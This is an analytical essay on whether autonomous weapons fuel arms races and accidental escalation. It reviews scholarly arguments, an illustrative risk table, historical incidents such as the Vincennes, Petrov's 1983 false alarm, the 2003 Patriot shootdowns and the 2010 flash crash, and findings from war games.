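Some scholars doubt that the present competition is an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre concluded that there was no AI arms race. He used a definition that requires rivals' military spending to grow abnormally fast, by more than 10% a year where 4 or 5% would be normal. One estimate put US defence spending on AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget.

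His test works better for battleships than for software, because a state that already owns armed drones could make some of them autonomous without spending much. A race in autonomy might therefore barely show in a defence budget. If an arms race only requires each side to build in response to the other, spending figures cannot rule one out.

The disagreement is also narrower than the title suggests, because Scharre accepted that something close to what Gubrud feared could happen. He thought states faced a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, and that this could produce an "arms race in speed". Each side would automate more of its forces to keep up, but neither would gain a lasting advantage, and both would end up with less control over the fighting.

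A security dilemma is more dangerous when new weapons favour attackers, because each state then has more reason to fear its neighbour and to strike early. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats whether they do as unsettled, because cheap drones and constant surveillance in Ukraine have made massed armoured attacks ruinously expensive. The balance might also shift as arsenals grow. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, describes a model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe in which investment in cyber weapons helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern that might also apply to drone swarms. Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, argues that some uses of new weapons may strengthen defences, particularly if arms control limits the weapons' qualities as well as their number. That argument would support rules that permit short-range defences and restrict weapons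 that roam in search of targets, much like the exceptions Gubrud proposed in 2015.

### How a crisis could turn into a war

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) gives the most systematic account of the danger. It draws on the Cold War, when analysts worried about both arms races and crisis instability. Missiles that carried several warheads, for example, made a first strike more threatening and so increased the pressure to launch before enemy warheads arrived. Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to cause both problems.

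Altmann and Sauer begin by arguing that autonomous weapons are easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A nuclear programme needs ores and centrifuges, which other governments can try to control, whereas the parts for autonomy come largely from commercial industry. The laser sensors used in self-driving cars, for example, had fallen in price from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Autonomy is mostly software, which is easy to copy and which hackers can steal. Altmann and Sauer thought that any country already developing armed drones could obtain autonomous weapons of some military value, and the number of such countries had risen from two in 2001 to ten in 2016.

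Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, is less sure. He accepts that someone may soon be able to rig a cheap drone to dive at anything that moves, but he expects weapons good enough to matter against the United States to be complex and to remain limited to advanced militaries for some time. This dispute matters more for terrorism than for war between the major nuclear powers, which already have advanced militaries. Easy copying might even discourage a race between them, because a country whose rivals can match a new weapon within a year gains only a year's advantage by building it first.

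In Altmann and Sauer's account, the central danger is an encounter between opposing swarms that are close to each other during a severe crisis. A swarm that waits for a human decision might not survive an attack, so each side's software has to react to signs of one within a fraction of a second, by evading or firing back. One side's software might mistake sun glint for a rocket flame, or misread a sudden manoeuvre. If it fires, the other swarm is under real attack and responds. The two states could then end up at war even if both programs work as designed from that point on.

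Programs that react to each other have gone wrong in this way in civilian life. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing software pushed the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in. After events such as the 2010 "flash crash" in US shares, market authorities improved the mechanisms that halt trading when prices move too fast, but states have no authority above them that could halt a battle.

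Altmann and Sauer also point out that officers had time to check whether nuclear alarms were false during the Cold War, because ballistic missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers several hours. Swarms at close quarters would leave no time for such checks before the first exchange of fire. The comparison is limited, though, because a government that believed a false nuclear alarm might have launched nuclear weapons straight away, whereas a clash between swarms would at first destroy only machines, and leaders might still have hours to decide what to do next.

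Autonomous weapons could also make deliberate attacks more tempting. An attacker would risk no pilots, could use cheap, disposable drones, and could overwhelm defences by striking from many directions at once. Altmann and Sauer cite an American test in October 2016 with 103 Perdix micro-drones, which adjusted their formation collectively. Fighter jets had released Perdix drones in flight, so even very small drones could reach distant targets. A drone of that size could carry only a few hundred grams, but that might be enough to assassinate a leader or damage sensitive equipment. Altmann and Sauer concede that none of these features is radically new and that cheap weapons are not necessarily more likely to be used, but they think the combination would reward whoever attacked first.

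The sensitive equipment might include the antennas and sensors that nuclear forces depend on. Even if an attacker had little hope of disarming its enemy this way, the possibility alone would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous.

Burgess Laird's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020) gives an example of how such fears might escalate a war. Russia has invaded the Baltic states around 2030, and NATO sends autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO sees this as an ordinary step in driving out an invader, but Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks as the targets. Even though every autonomous weapon hits its intended target, Russia's leaders might conclude that NATO is preparing to disarm them, and they might use nuclear weapons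 while they still can.

Laird adds that autonomous weapons could make it harder to signal restraint. A government that wants to end the fighting may slow its attacks. People on the other side might recognise the gesture, but weapons programmed to exploit every opening could respond to the lull by advancing.

Altmann and Sauer limit their claim about escalation to cases where both rivals have autonomous weapons. They consider a narrower remedy than a ban, an agreement among the leading states to restrict encounters between swarms and exclude nuclear forces as targets. They doubt that any state with autonomous weapons would agree, because it would lose too much military capability. That is a weak reason to prefer a ban, because those states would lose even more capability under one. Their better reason is that the narrower agreement would not address the legal and ethical objections.

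### How small risks add up

A single encounter between automated forces might be very unlikely to start a war, but the risk adds up over repeated encounters. Suppose, for illustration, that two automated forces meet 100 times and that each encounter has a 0.1% chance of runaway escalation. The chance of getting through all 100 encounters safely is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so the chance of at least one runaway escalation is about 9.5%.

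If a person must approve any use of force, and this check stops 95% of the runaway cases, the chance per encounter falls to 0.005% and the chance over 100 encounters falls to about 0.5%. The table shows how these chances change if the check is less reliable or the forces meet more often.

| Runaway cases that the human check stops | Chance over 100 encounters | Chance over 300 encounters |
|---|---|---|
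| None | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 13.9% |
| 80% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the chance of runaway escalation per encounter, and the total risk depends almost entirely on it. If that chance were one in a million, 100 encounters without any human check would carry a total risk of 0.01%. The calculation also treats the encounters as independent. A near miss might lead both sides to correct their software, while in a severe crisis many encounters could occur within days, each more dangerous than usual. A runaway exchange between machines also would not necessarily lead to war. If leaders stopped nine out of ten, the 9.5% risk of a runaway exchange would become a risk of war of about 1%.

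Theory can therefore show that a mechanism for accidental war exists and what would make it more or less dangerous, but not how probable such a war is.

### Whether people would catch the error

The value of human control in this calculation depends on how often the person notices that the machine is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and miss its errors, could make that rate much lower than 95%.

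*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reviews evidence that people can trust automated systems too much. In flight simulations, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid made more mistakes than people without one. They overlooked problems that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted their training. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot air defence system had the final say over each launch, yet they trusted the system and shot down two friendly aircraft. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

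Automation bias is a particular problem when human operators are meant to catch false alarms, because a false alarm can occur when the machine gives a wrong reading with high confidence. An operator whose system has been right 999 times has little reason to doubt it the next time, and may have no information other than the faulty reading on the screen.

Even so, a weak check is better than none. If the operator stops only half of the runaway cases, the risk over 100 encounters is 4.9%, about half of what it would be without a check. The check would be useless only if the operator approved everything. People can also trust machines too little. Horowitz and his co-authors cite experiments in which people preferred human forecasters to an algorithm even after watching the algorithm do better. In the best-known false nuclear alarm, in 1983, the Soviet officer on duty doubted a warning that his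 system rated as highly reliable.

Training can help, and Patriot crews now practise for such situations. Time matters at least as much. An officer with ten minutes can call another radar station, but one with two seconds can only accept or reject what the screen shows. A rule requiring human approval would therefore do more good if it also kept opposing forces far enough apart to give officers time to check. Gubrud's ban would not keep forces apart by itself, but it would remove the pressure to match an enemy that fires without waiting for approval.

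### Why the danger may be smaller

Michael Horowitz has studied these questions longer than most and is more cautious about them than Gubrud or Altmann and Sauer. His 2019 article "When Speed Kills" focuses on two features of autonomous weapons. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* lists these as the potential for greater operational speed and for less human control over battlefield choices. Both features could make war more likely, but they also give governments reasons to hold back.

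Speed helps a military win quickly, but a military can also lose quickly. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz warned that fear of a quick defeat could lead the leaders of nuclear states to automate their ability to strike first. According to Grauer's review, Horowitz's 2019 article finds that speed could reward whoever attacks first in a crisis. But a commander who is unsure whether the weapons will work, or how the enemy's weapons are programmed to respond, may hesitate to use them. In that case, the unpredictability that alarms Gubrud would deter the commander.

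Horowitz applied similar reasoning to the arms race. Governments cannot easily tell how far their rivals have got, because much of the research also has civilian uses. That uncertainty could drive a race if fear of falling behind outweighed officers' reluctance to field unproven weapons. He thought such a race unlikely in the short term and was unsure about the long term. A treaty is also harder to write because negotiators would have to limit weapons whose abilities they do not yet understand.

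These replies depend on commanders knowing how uncertain they are, but an officer with automation bias may feel sure that the system will work. Doubt would discourage a general from ordering a surprise attack, but it would not stop a swarm that already had permission to return fire, because no person would still have a decision to make.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that many warnings assume governments will act against their own interests. Militaries want their systems to work, and a weapon with serious safety flaws does not. They test equipment before they field it, and difficulty in testing AI has slowed its adoption in the US armed forces. Leaders also want to control escalation and keep their options open. Horowitz adds that tired, angry or badly trained people cause many errors in war, and that algorithms might prevent some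 of them.

The argument is persuasive for the most dangerous systems, especially nuclear ones, but it has two weaknesses as a reply to Gubrud. First, militaries sometimes cut corners. Scharre notes that managers developing the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, were under schedule pressure and carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a hazardous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Second, careful testing of one's own weapons does not cover their interaction with an enemy's.

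Horowitz expects the risk from AI to change as people gain experience with it. At first, people expect more from a technology than it can do, and automation bias is most likely. Trust may then fall too far, perhaps after accidents, so that militaries ignore systems that would help them. Eventually, expectations match performance. On this view, the most dangerous period comes early, when forces field the weapons before they understand them. That could be a reasonable argument for a temporary halt, although Altmann and Sauer rejected a moratorium because any state could break it so easily. Horowitz prefers confidence-building measures. He also writes that the evidence does not yet allow a strong empirical claim, "or even a weak one", about AI and nuclear stability.

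### Confidence in a second strike

Horowitz's main prediction in the 2026 article is that a state's willingness to automate its nuclear forces will depend on how confident it is in its second-strike capability. A state that is sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason to risk using unreliable automation, but one that fears losing its arsenal might accept the risk of accidents in return for a faster response. Horowitz suggests that this may explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions while Russia has explored uncrewed nuclear weapons. North Korea and Pakistan might also be tempted to automate.

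If this is right, the danger from autonomous weapons depends heavily on whether they can threaten nuclear forces. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green give reasons to doubt that the usual example, a swarm of submarine-hunting drones, would work. Small underwater drones have limited battery power and can carry only short-range sensors, so covering even part of an ocean would take enormous numbers. Water limits communication to short distances and low data rates. If a drone found a submarine, the swarm would have to track it as it tried to escape until an armed vessel arrived, which could take hours or days. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to do this to every enemy submarine at almost the same time. Mobile missiles on land pose a similar problem, because they may have moved by the time a weapon reaches them.

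These obstacles make a successful disarming strike unlikely, at least with the technology of 2019, but they are less likely to prevent panic. The same authors warn that leaders who merely believed their deterrent was in danger might put nuclear forces on higher alert or let local commanders decide on a launch. Autonomous weapons could also reduce governments' confidence in their ability to launch a second strike, and Horowitz expects governments to take more risks when that confidence falls.

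The balance of conventional forces could have a similar effect. A state losing badly to autonomous swarms might threaten to use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. But if the technology spreads widely and narrows the gap between strong and weak militaries, weaker nuclear powers might rely less on their nuclear weapons.

Horowitz's most reassuring arguments in 2026 are about nuclear systems themselves, where he expects leaders to be most careful. France, China, Britain and the United States have said they will not hand key nuclear decisions to AI. These promises do not address Gubrud's main worry, a conventional war that escalates out of control. Horowitz acknowledges that conventional uses of AI could put pressure on stability even if countries made their nuclear systems as safe as possible.

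### More time and lower stakes

Autonomous systems might also make some crises easier to manage. Software that processes satellite and drone data could detect a missile launch sooner, giving leaders more time to think, or show that no attack was under way. A government would have less to gain from a surprise attack if it knew its rival could see its forces clearly. These benefits support automated surveillance more than autonomous weapons, and a ban on weapons that select and attack targets would not prevent such surveillance.

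Losing a machine may also provoke less anger than losing a crew. In one of Leys's imagined crises, an American fighter and its autonomous escorts fly through airspace that China claims in the South China Sea. A Chinese drone comes too close, and one of the escorts rams it to protect the pilot. Leys thinks both governments would be less likely to escalate than if a pilot had died. He compares the public outcry when Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December.

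But governments might then send out more patrols, because they would be risking less. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make such crises "more likely but less dangerous". If encounters became three times as common, each would have to be about a third as dangerous to keep the total risk the same, and the two changes would not necessarily balance.

In another of his scenarios, a Russian air defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying politicians, and Russia says its autonomous targeting system may have malfunctioned, a claim nobody can check. The United States does not want to fight Russia on behalf of its ally, and it can avoid doing so by treating the incident as an accident. Leys admits that leaders might still hold the weapon's owner responsible and feel they had to retaliate. If the excuse worked, a government could also attack on purpose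 and blame the software, and its rivals would eventually stop believing such claims.

Two scenarios concern whether American commitments are believed. American troops in South Korea help deter an invasion partly because their deaths would draw the United States into the war. If robotic sentries replaced them, South Korea might doubt American promises and seek its own nuclear weapons. The United States could program the sentries to attack automatically if the North invaded, but then a software fault or a large military exercise might start a war. In the second scenario, a dictatorship is attacking refugees, and stealthy autonomous aircraft allow the United States to intervene without risking pilots. Leys suggests that if the United States warned the regime and then acted on the warning, its other commitments might become more believable. But being able to fight without risking pilots could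 also tempt a government into less justified wars.

His last scenario comes closest to Gubrud's. An American drone identifies a Chinese air defence radar as hostile and fires first. The clash destroys both machines and the records that might have explained it, and each side accuses the other. In the war that follows, the two countries destroy much of each other's communications in the Pacific. The United States has already sent out autonomous submersibles with orders to sink Chinese warships. Two weeks later, the governments agree to a ceasefire, but one of the submersibles cannot receive the news and sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they cannot call the others back, and China breaks off the talks.

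## Past accidents, past arms races and what followed them

Nobody has yet fought the machine-speed war that Gubrud fears. The closest evidence comes from accidents with systems that were already heavily automated, some of which he cites. These accidents show whether the machine or the person was wrong, and how much time people had to find out.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard.

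The ship's Aegis air defence system had tracked the aircraft correctly. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found from the system's data tapes that the plane was climbing steadily and transmitting only a civilian identification code. The crew came to believe it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. One operator saw a military code and announced an F-14, but he had left his equipment pointed at the airfield, and the signal probably came from an aircraft on the ground. When an officer called out that the contact might be a commercial flight, the captain, William Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. Another crew member then reported that the aircraft was losing altitude, although his own screen showed it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed this on without checking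 the screen in front of him. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he already expects.

Rogers had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. For most of that time he was directing the gun battle, with one of his two main guns jammed. He made the decision only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that the aircraft was descending.

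Human error therefore appears to have been decisive. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. This is the best evidence in these cases that a machine might do better than a person.

It is not conclusive, partly because the equipment contributed to the confusion. The large screens could not show altitude, and the device that read identification codes did not automatically follow the aircraft an operator had selected. Cox adds in *The Fog of War* (2018) that Rogers asked about the airliner using a track number that the computer had since reassigned to a US Navy jet, which really was descending. Fogarty found no mix-up over the airliner's final number, 4131. But his timeline shows its earlier number, 4474, assigned to an aircraft 110 miles away two minutes before the launch, so Cox's account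 is plausible.

An autonomous Aegis system with perfect data might also have fired and killed the 290 people aboard if it had followed the reasoning of Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe doubted that the altitude error had been decisive. He reasoned that the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered warnings, and that it could still have attacked from 13,000 feet.

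On a nearby frigate, USS Sides, Commander David Carlson correctly judged the same aircraft to be civilian. It was climbing, it emitted no fighter radar signals, and it did not react when he pointed his missile radar at it. According to Cox, Carlson kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that the crew of the more advanced cruiser had better information than he did.

Many Iranians still believe that the attack was deliberate. But Iran did not widen its conflict with the United States in response, and two weeks after the attack it accepted a United Nations ceasefire in its war with Iraq.

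### The Soviet false alarm, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The computers rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned.

Petrov took less than five minutes to judge that the alert was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system had flaws. Operators watching for missiles by other means had seen nothing. He was also suspicious because the alert had passed 28 or 29 checks so easily. Even so, he told the BBC in *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that he had put the odds of a false alarm at 50-50. Twenty-three minutes later, the absence of explosions confirmed that he was right.

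In *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001) think the likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The satellite's designers had chosen its viewing angle to reduce interference from sunlight, but near the equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The extra checks did not help because they all relied on the same misleading light.

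Petrov correctly judged that the warning system had raised a false alarm, but it is less clear that he prevented a war. A chapter in Boulanin's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019) describes Soviet policy as "launch on warning", which meant firing as soon as the warning system reported an attack. If so, a false alarm was extremely dangerous, although the same chapter notes that the decision to launch was not Petrov's and that no other source supported the alert. Other specialists deny that the policy existed. They say that Soviet forces would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, that several command centres above Petrov would have reviewed the alarm, and that the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary order preparing forces to retaliate. In that case, Petrov removed one source of danger in a system that had several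 safeguards.

The Petrov case is still a reason not to let a machine act on its own estimate of its reliability. Petrov could doubt the alert because he understood something about how the system worked. Doubting an alert from an artificial intelligence system may be harder because, as *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out, people do not normally know how such a system reaches its conclusions.

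### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The Patriot air defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. In Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

The software had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. Operators saw such classifications as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft also performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. A British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide.

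After that accident, commanders tried to add a human check by telling batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could then stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone had taken a second look. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how this led to the loss of the F-18. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

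An Army board recommended a reprimand because it thought the officer had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the 1970s, disagreed, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. In 1992 he had warned against relying on automatic mode. Human judgement failed to prevent either accident. In the second, a human order set off the launch, but only because "ready" meant something different to the officer than it did in the software.

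The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operators had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq they faced only nine enemy ballistic missiles, amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Patriot batteries mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft twice, an error rate of about 0.005% of those flights. But with so few real targets, the two mistakes made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

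This arithmetic is worse in Gubrud's scenario, a crisis before any fighting has begun. There are no real attacks to intercept, so every automatic engagement would be a mistake, however accurate the software.

Automation also saved lives in Iraq. Patriot shot down eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none caused damage. Hawley accepts that people cannot direct every step of a ballistic missile interception in the time available. The Defense Science Board therefore recommended more operator control but did not suggest abandoning automation. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing went further and recommended running the system manually.

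### The flash crash, 2010

At 2.32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an American investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the US market regulators' report that September, the program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Much of the buying came from high-frequency traders, whose software soon began trading the contracts back and forth. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

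At 2.45 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the contract's price then began to recover. Some individual shares kept trading for several more minutes at prices as low as one cent and as high as $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

A person's decision to sell without a price limit helped cause the crash, but no person could have intervened during those 14 seconds. A machine stopped the fall by pausing trading under a rule that people had written in advance. The pause gave traders time to reconsider, and some came back to buy.

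Prosecutors said that Navinder Sarao, a British trader, added to the selling pressure during the 2010 flash crash. He later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market with large orders that he intended to cancel. An enemy could try to provoke automated weapons in a similar way, with a stronger motive and no regulator to punish it.

### Why states have no circuit breaker

Automatic pauses, or circuit breakers, work in markets for reasons that do not hold between enemies. Every trade in a contract passes through an exchange, which can stop all of them at once. Nobody can profit by trading there during the pause, whereas a military that keeps firing while its enemy pauses may win the battle. An exchange can also cancel trades afterwards, which is impossible with military losses such as a sunken ship.

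Two states could program their weapons to stop after a first exchange of fire, but each would have to trust the other's secret software. They would also have to agree on what counted as the first exchange, and no such agreement exists.

Hotlines and incident agreements partly fill this gap. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, long messages between Moscow and Washington could take half a day to send, translate and decode. The two governments opened a direct link the following year. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which forbade their navies to simulate attacks on each other's ships and set up regular meetings to discuss dangerous encounters.

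An incident agreement makes a clash less likely by keeping forces apart and making their behaviour more predictable. A hotline can help leaders stop a clash from growing once it has started, but neither measure can interrupt an exchange that lasts a few seconds.

A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Vincennes had a similar problem contacting an airliner in 1988. It sent seven warnings on a military distress frequency and three on a civilian one, but none on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using.

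### Whether arms races lead to war

Gubrud's argument also depends on the arms race itself being dangerous, and political scientists have tested whether arms races in general precede wars. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. He estimated how fast each state's military spending was growing just before the dispute and multiplied the two rates. He counted the pair as in an arms race if the product exceeded a set threshold.

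His results were striking, but Paul Diehl obtained much weaker ones in 1983 from a revised list of 86 disputes.

| | Disputes | Ended in war | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, arms race | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Wallace, no arms race | 71 | 3 | 4% |
| Diehl, arms race | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Diehl, no arms race | 74 | 10 | 14% |

Much of the difference comes from how they counted. Wallace treated each pair of opponents in a large war as a separate case, so the two world wars supplied many of his 23. Those cases are not independent, because Germany's decisions in 1914 affected its wars with Britain, France and Russia alike. Diehl combined related disputes. He also required both states to be building up, at about 8% a year over three years. Wallace multiplied the two states' growth rates, which could produce a high score when only one side was arming quickly.

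Susan Sample tried to resolve the disagreement in 1997. She found that disputes were more likely to end in war during a mutual build-up, though the effect was smaller than Wallace had reported. Her work also suggests that the link was much stronger before the Second World War than after.

All these studies began with disputes, so they left out any arms race that deterred both sides from starting a dispute. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison addressed this in 2005 by studying pairs of rival states whether or not they were in a dispute. Rivals in an arms race were more likely to have disputes and to fight wars. Katzke and Futerman cite this study in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) to support the claim that arms races can cause conflict.

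The central difficulty is that states also arm because they expect war. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pairs of rivals expect to fight. Of these, 80% arm and half go to war. Of the other 800, 10% arm and 5% go to war. In both groups, arming does not change the chance of war. Altogether 240 pairs arm, and 84 of them, or 35%, go to war. Of the 760 that do not arm, 56 go to war, or about 7%. Arms races would then seem to make war almost five times as likely, even though they had no effect.

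Comparing rivals only with other rivals reduces this problem but does not remove it, because some rivals expect war more than others. The evidence therefore supports treating an arms race as a warning sign of war. It gives weaker support to the idea that stopping the race would prevent the war, especially when the race is in software and barely shows up in budgets.

### 1914 and the Cold War

The arms race before the First World War is the usual example of one that ended in war. Germany enlarged its army in 1913, France extended military service from two years to three, and Russia began a military programme due for completion in 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, feared that Germany would soon be unable to defeat Russia and argued that if war had to come, it should come early. Katzke and Futerman make the general point that a state that cannot keep pace may act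 before its rival gets too far ahead. In this respect the arms race probably made war more likely and did not merely reflect an expectation of it.

Military plans then left leaders fewer choices. Russia's general mobilisation led Germany to mobilise, and Germany's plan required an immediate attack on France through Belgium. When the Kaiser asked on 1 August to send the army only against Russia, Moltke told him it was impossible.

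But the 1914 crisis lasted more than five weeks, from the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June to Britain's entry into the war on 4 August. People had time to think, and the Kaiser and the Tsar exchanged personal telegrams. A telegram from the Kaiser persuaded the Tsar to cancel general mobilisation on 29 July, but the Tsar's ministers and generals changed his mind the next day. The crisis is therefore good evidence that rivalry and rigid plans can push governments towards war, but not that a war can move too fast for people to stop. It also shows that direct communication between leaders may fail to prevent war.

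The Cold War arms race was even larger, yet the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly on a large scale. The Soviet Union alone had 39,197 nuclear warheads in 1985, according to Boulanin's volume. The obvious difference from 1914 is that each side could still retaliate after a nuclear first strike, so neither had much to gain from attacking early. Arms control and luck may have helped too.

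In a race in autonomous weapons between today's nuclear powers, leaders would still fear nuclear retaliation, as they did in the Cold War. The race would resemble 1914 if the weapons made one side believe it was about to lose its ability to retaliate, or if commanders made plans that could work only at machine speed. The Cold War comparison is reassuring mainly about deliberate attacks, because fear of retaliation restrains leaders but does not prevent sensor errors.

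### What near-disasters can and cannot show

Petrov and Rogers are not a fair sample of officers under pressure, because people remember these accidents for their drama. Historians can record a false nuclear alarm only if the world survives it, so the people involved tend to look wise. Mistaken attacks with conventional weapons become famous because they killed someone, which tends to make those responsible look foolish. Comparing the two men therefore cannot show how often people catch a machine's mistakes.

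A single case can prove that a particular failure is possible. The loss of the F-18 proves that a safeguard can itself cause an accident, and the flash crash proves that programs can reinforce each other's actions in ways their owners did not intend. Estimating how often such failures occur requires a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong, and of these four cases, only Patriot's has even a rough count.

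The absence of a nuclear war does not prove that the safeguards were reliable. A US Senate inquiry in 1980 found that American warning systems had produced, in 18 months, about 150 false alarms serious enough to need evaluation. None led to war. But if each alarm had carried an independent 2% chance of causing one, the chance of getting through all 150 would have been 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. The record therefore makes a risk much above 2% per alarm unlikely, but it is consistent with a risk of 1% or of one in a million.

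## War games, survey experiments and simulations with AI models

In a war game, people make decisions in a fictional crisis. Researchers can give several groups the same crisis, change one detail and compare what the groups do. They can't do this with a real crisis, for example by rerunning the Soviet false alarm of 1983 with a different officer on duty. Survey experiments apply the same method to a written scenario. But participants know that nobody will die, so their choices are better evidence of how one detail changes behaviour than of how often a real crisis would end in war.

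### Machine speed and lower stakes

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND describe a war game that resembles what Gubrud feared. The players managed a conventional conflict with AI and autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. This is worrying because a government that wants to look determined might loosen human control just when an accident would do the most harm.

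This single exploratory game shows one way speed could cause escalation, but not how often that would happen or whether slower forces would have avoided it. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crews with machines might not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. That last point gives some reason to worry less than Leys does about robotic sentries in South Korea.

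Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran war games in which national security professionals responded to the loss of an aircraft (*Wargame of Drones*, 2022). They played a team planning air operations in a dispute between fictional countries, according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019). Some groups learned that the enemy had shot down a drone, and others that it had shot down a crewed aircraft. The groups that lost a drone escalated less, and a separate survey experiment supported the result.

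Like Leys, Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make states use force more often but help keep each crisis limited. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, shares the concern about more frequent use of force. The games began after the aircraft was lost, so they tested whether drones limit a crisis much more directly than whether they make states use force more often.

Real incidents also suggest that countries react less strongly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. In June 2019, at a time of high tension, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. The World (2022) attributes the absence of a wider war mainly to nobody having been on board. In 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone and then a crewed Russian jet, and Russia reacted far more strongly to the second incident, in which a pilot died. These cases are weaker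 evidence than the war games because drones and jets differ in other ways besides whether they carry a pilot.

RAND and Lin-Greenberg can both be right, because they studied different parts of a crisis. In Lin-Greenberg's games the drone was remotely piloted, and the people deciding how to respond to its loss had time to consider that no one had died. In RAND's game machines made some of the decisions, and their speed led to escalation. An uncrewed weapon can therefore lower the stakes of a clash while autonomy makes the clash harder to control.

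The two effects could also occur one after the other. Two autonomous patrols might misread each other and fire. If they destroy only machines, Lin-Greenberg's result suggests that leaders will find it easier to stop there. But if one patrol also sinks a crewed ship in the first few seconds, leaders lose that advantage before they hear about the incident. A rule that kept autonomous weapons away from crewed ships and aircraft might therefore preserve some of the restraint Lin-Greenberg found. Remotely piloted drones offer the same restraint without handing the decision to fire to a machine, so his result is not an argument against a ban.

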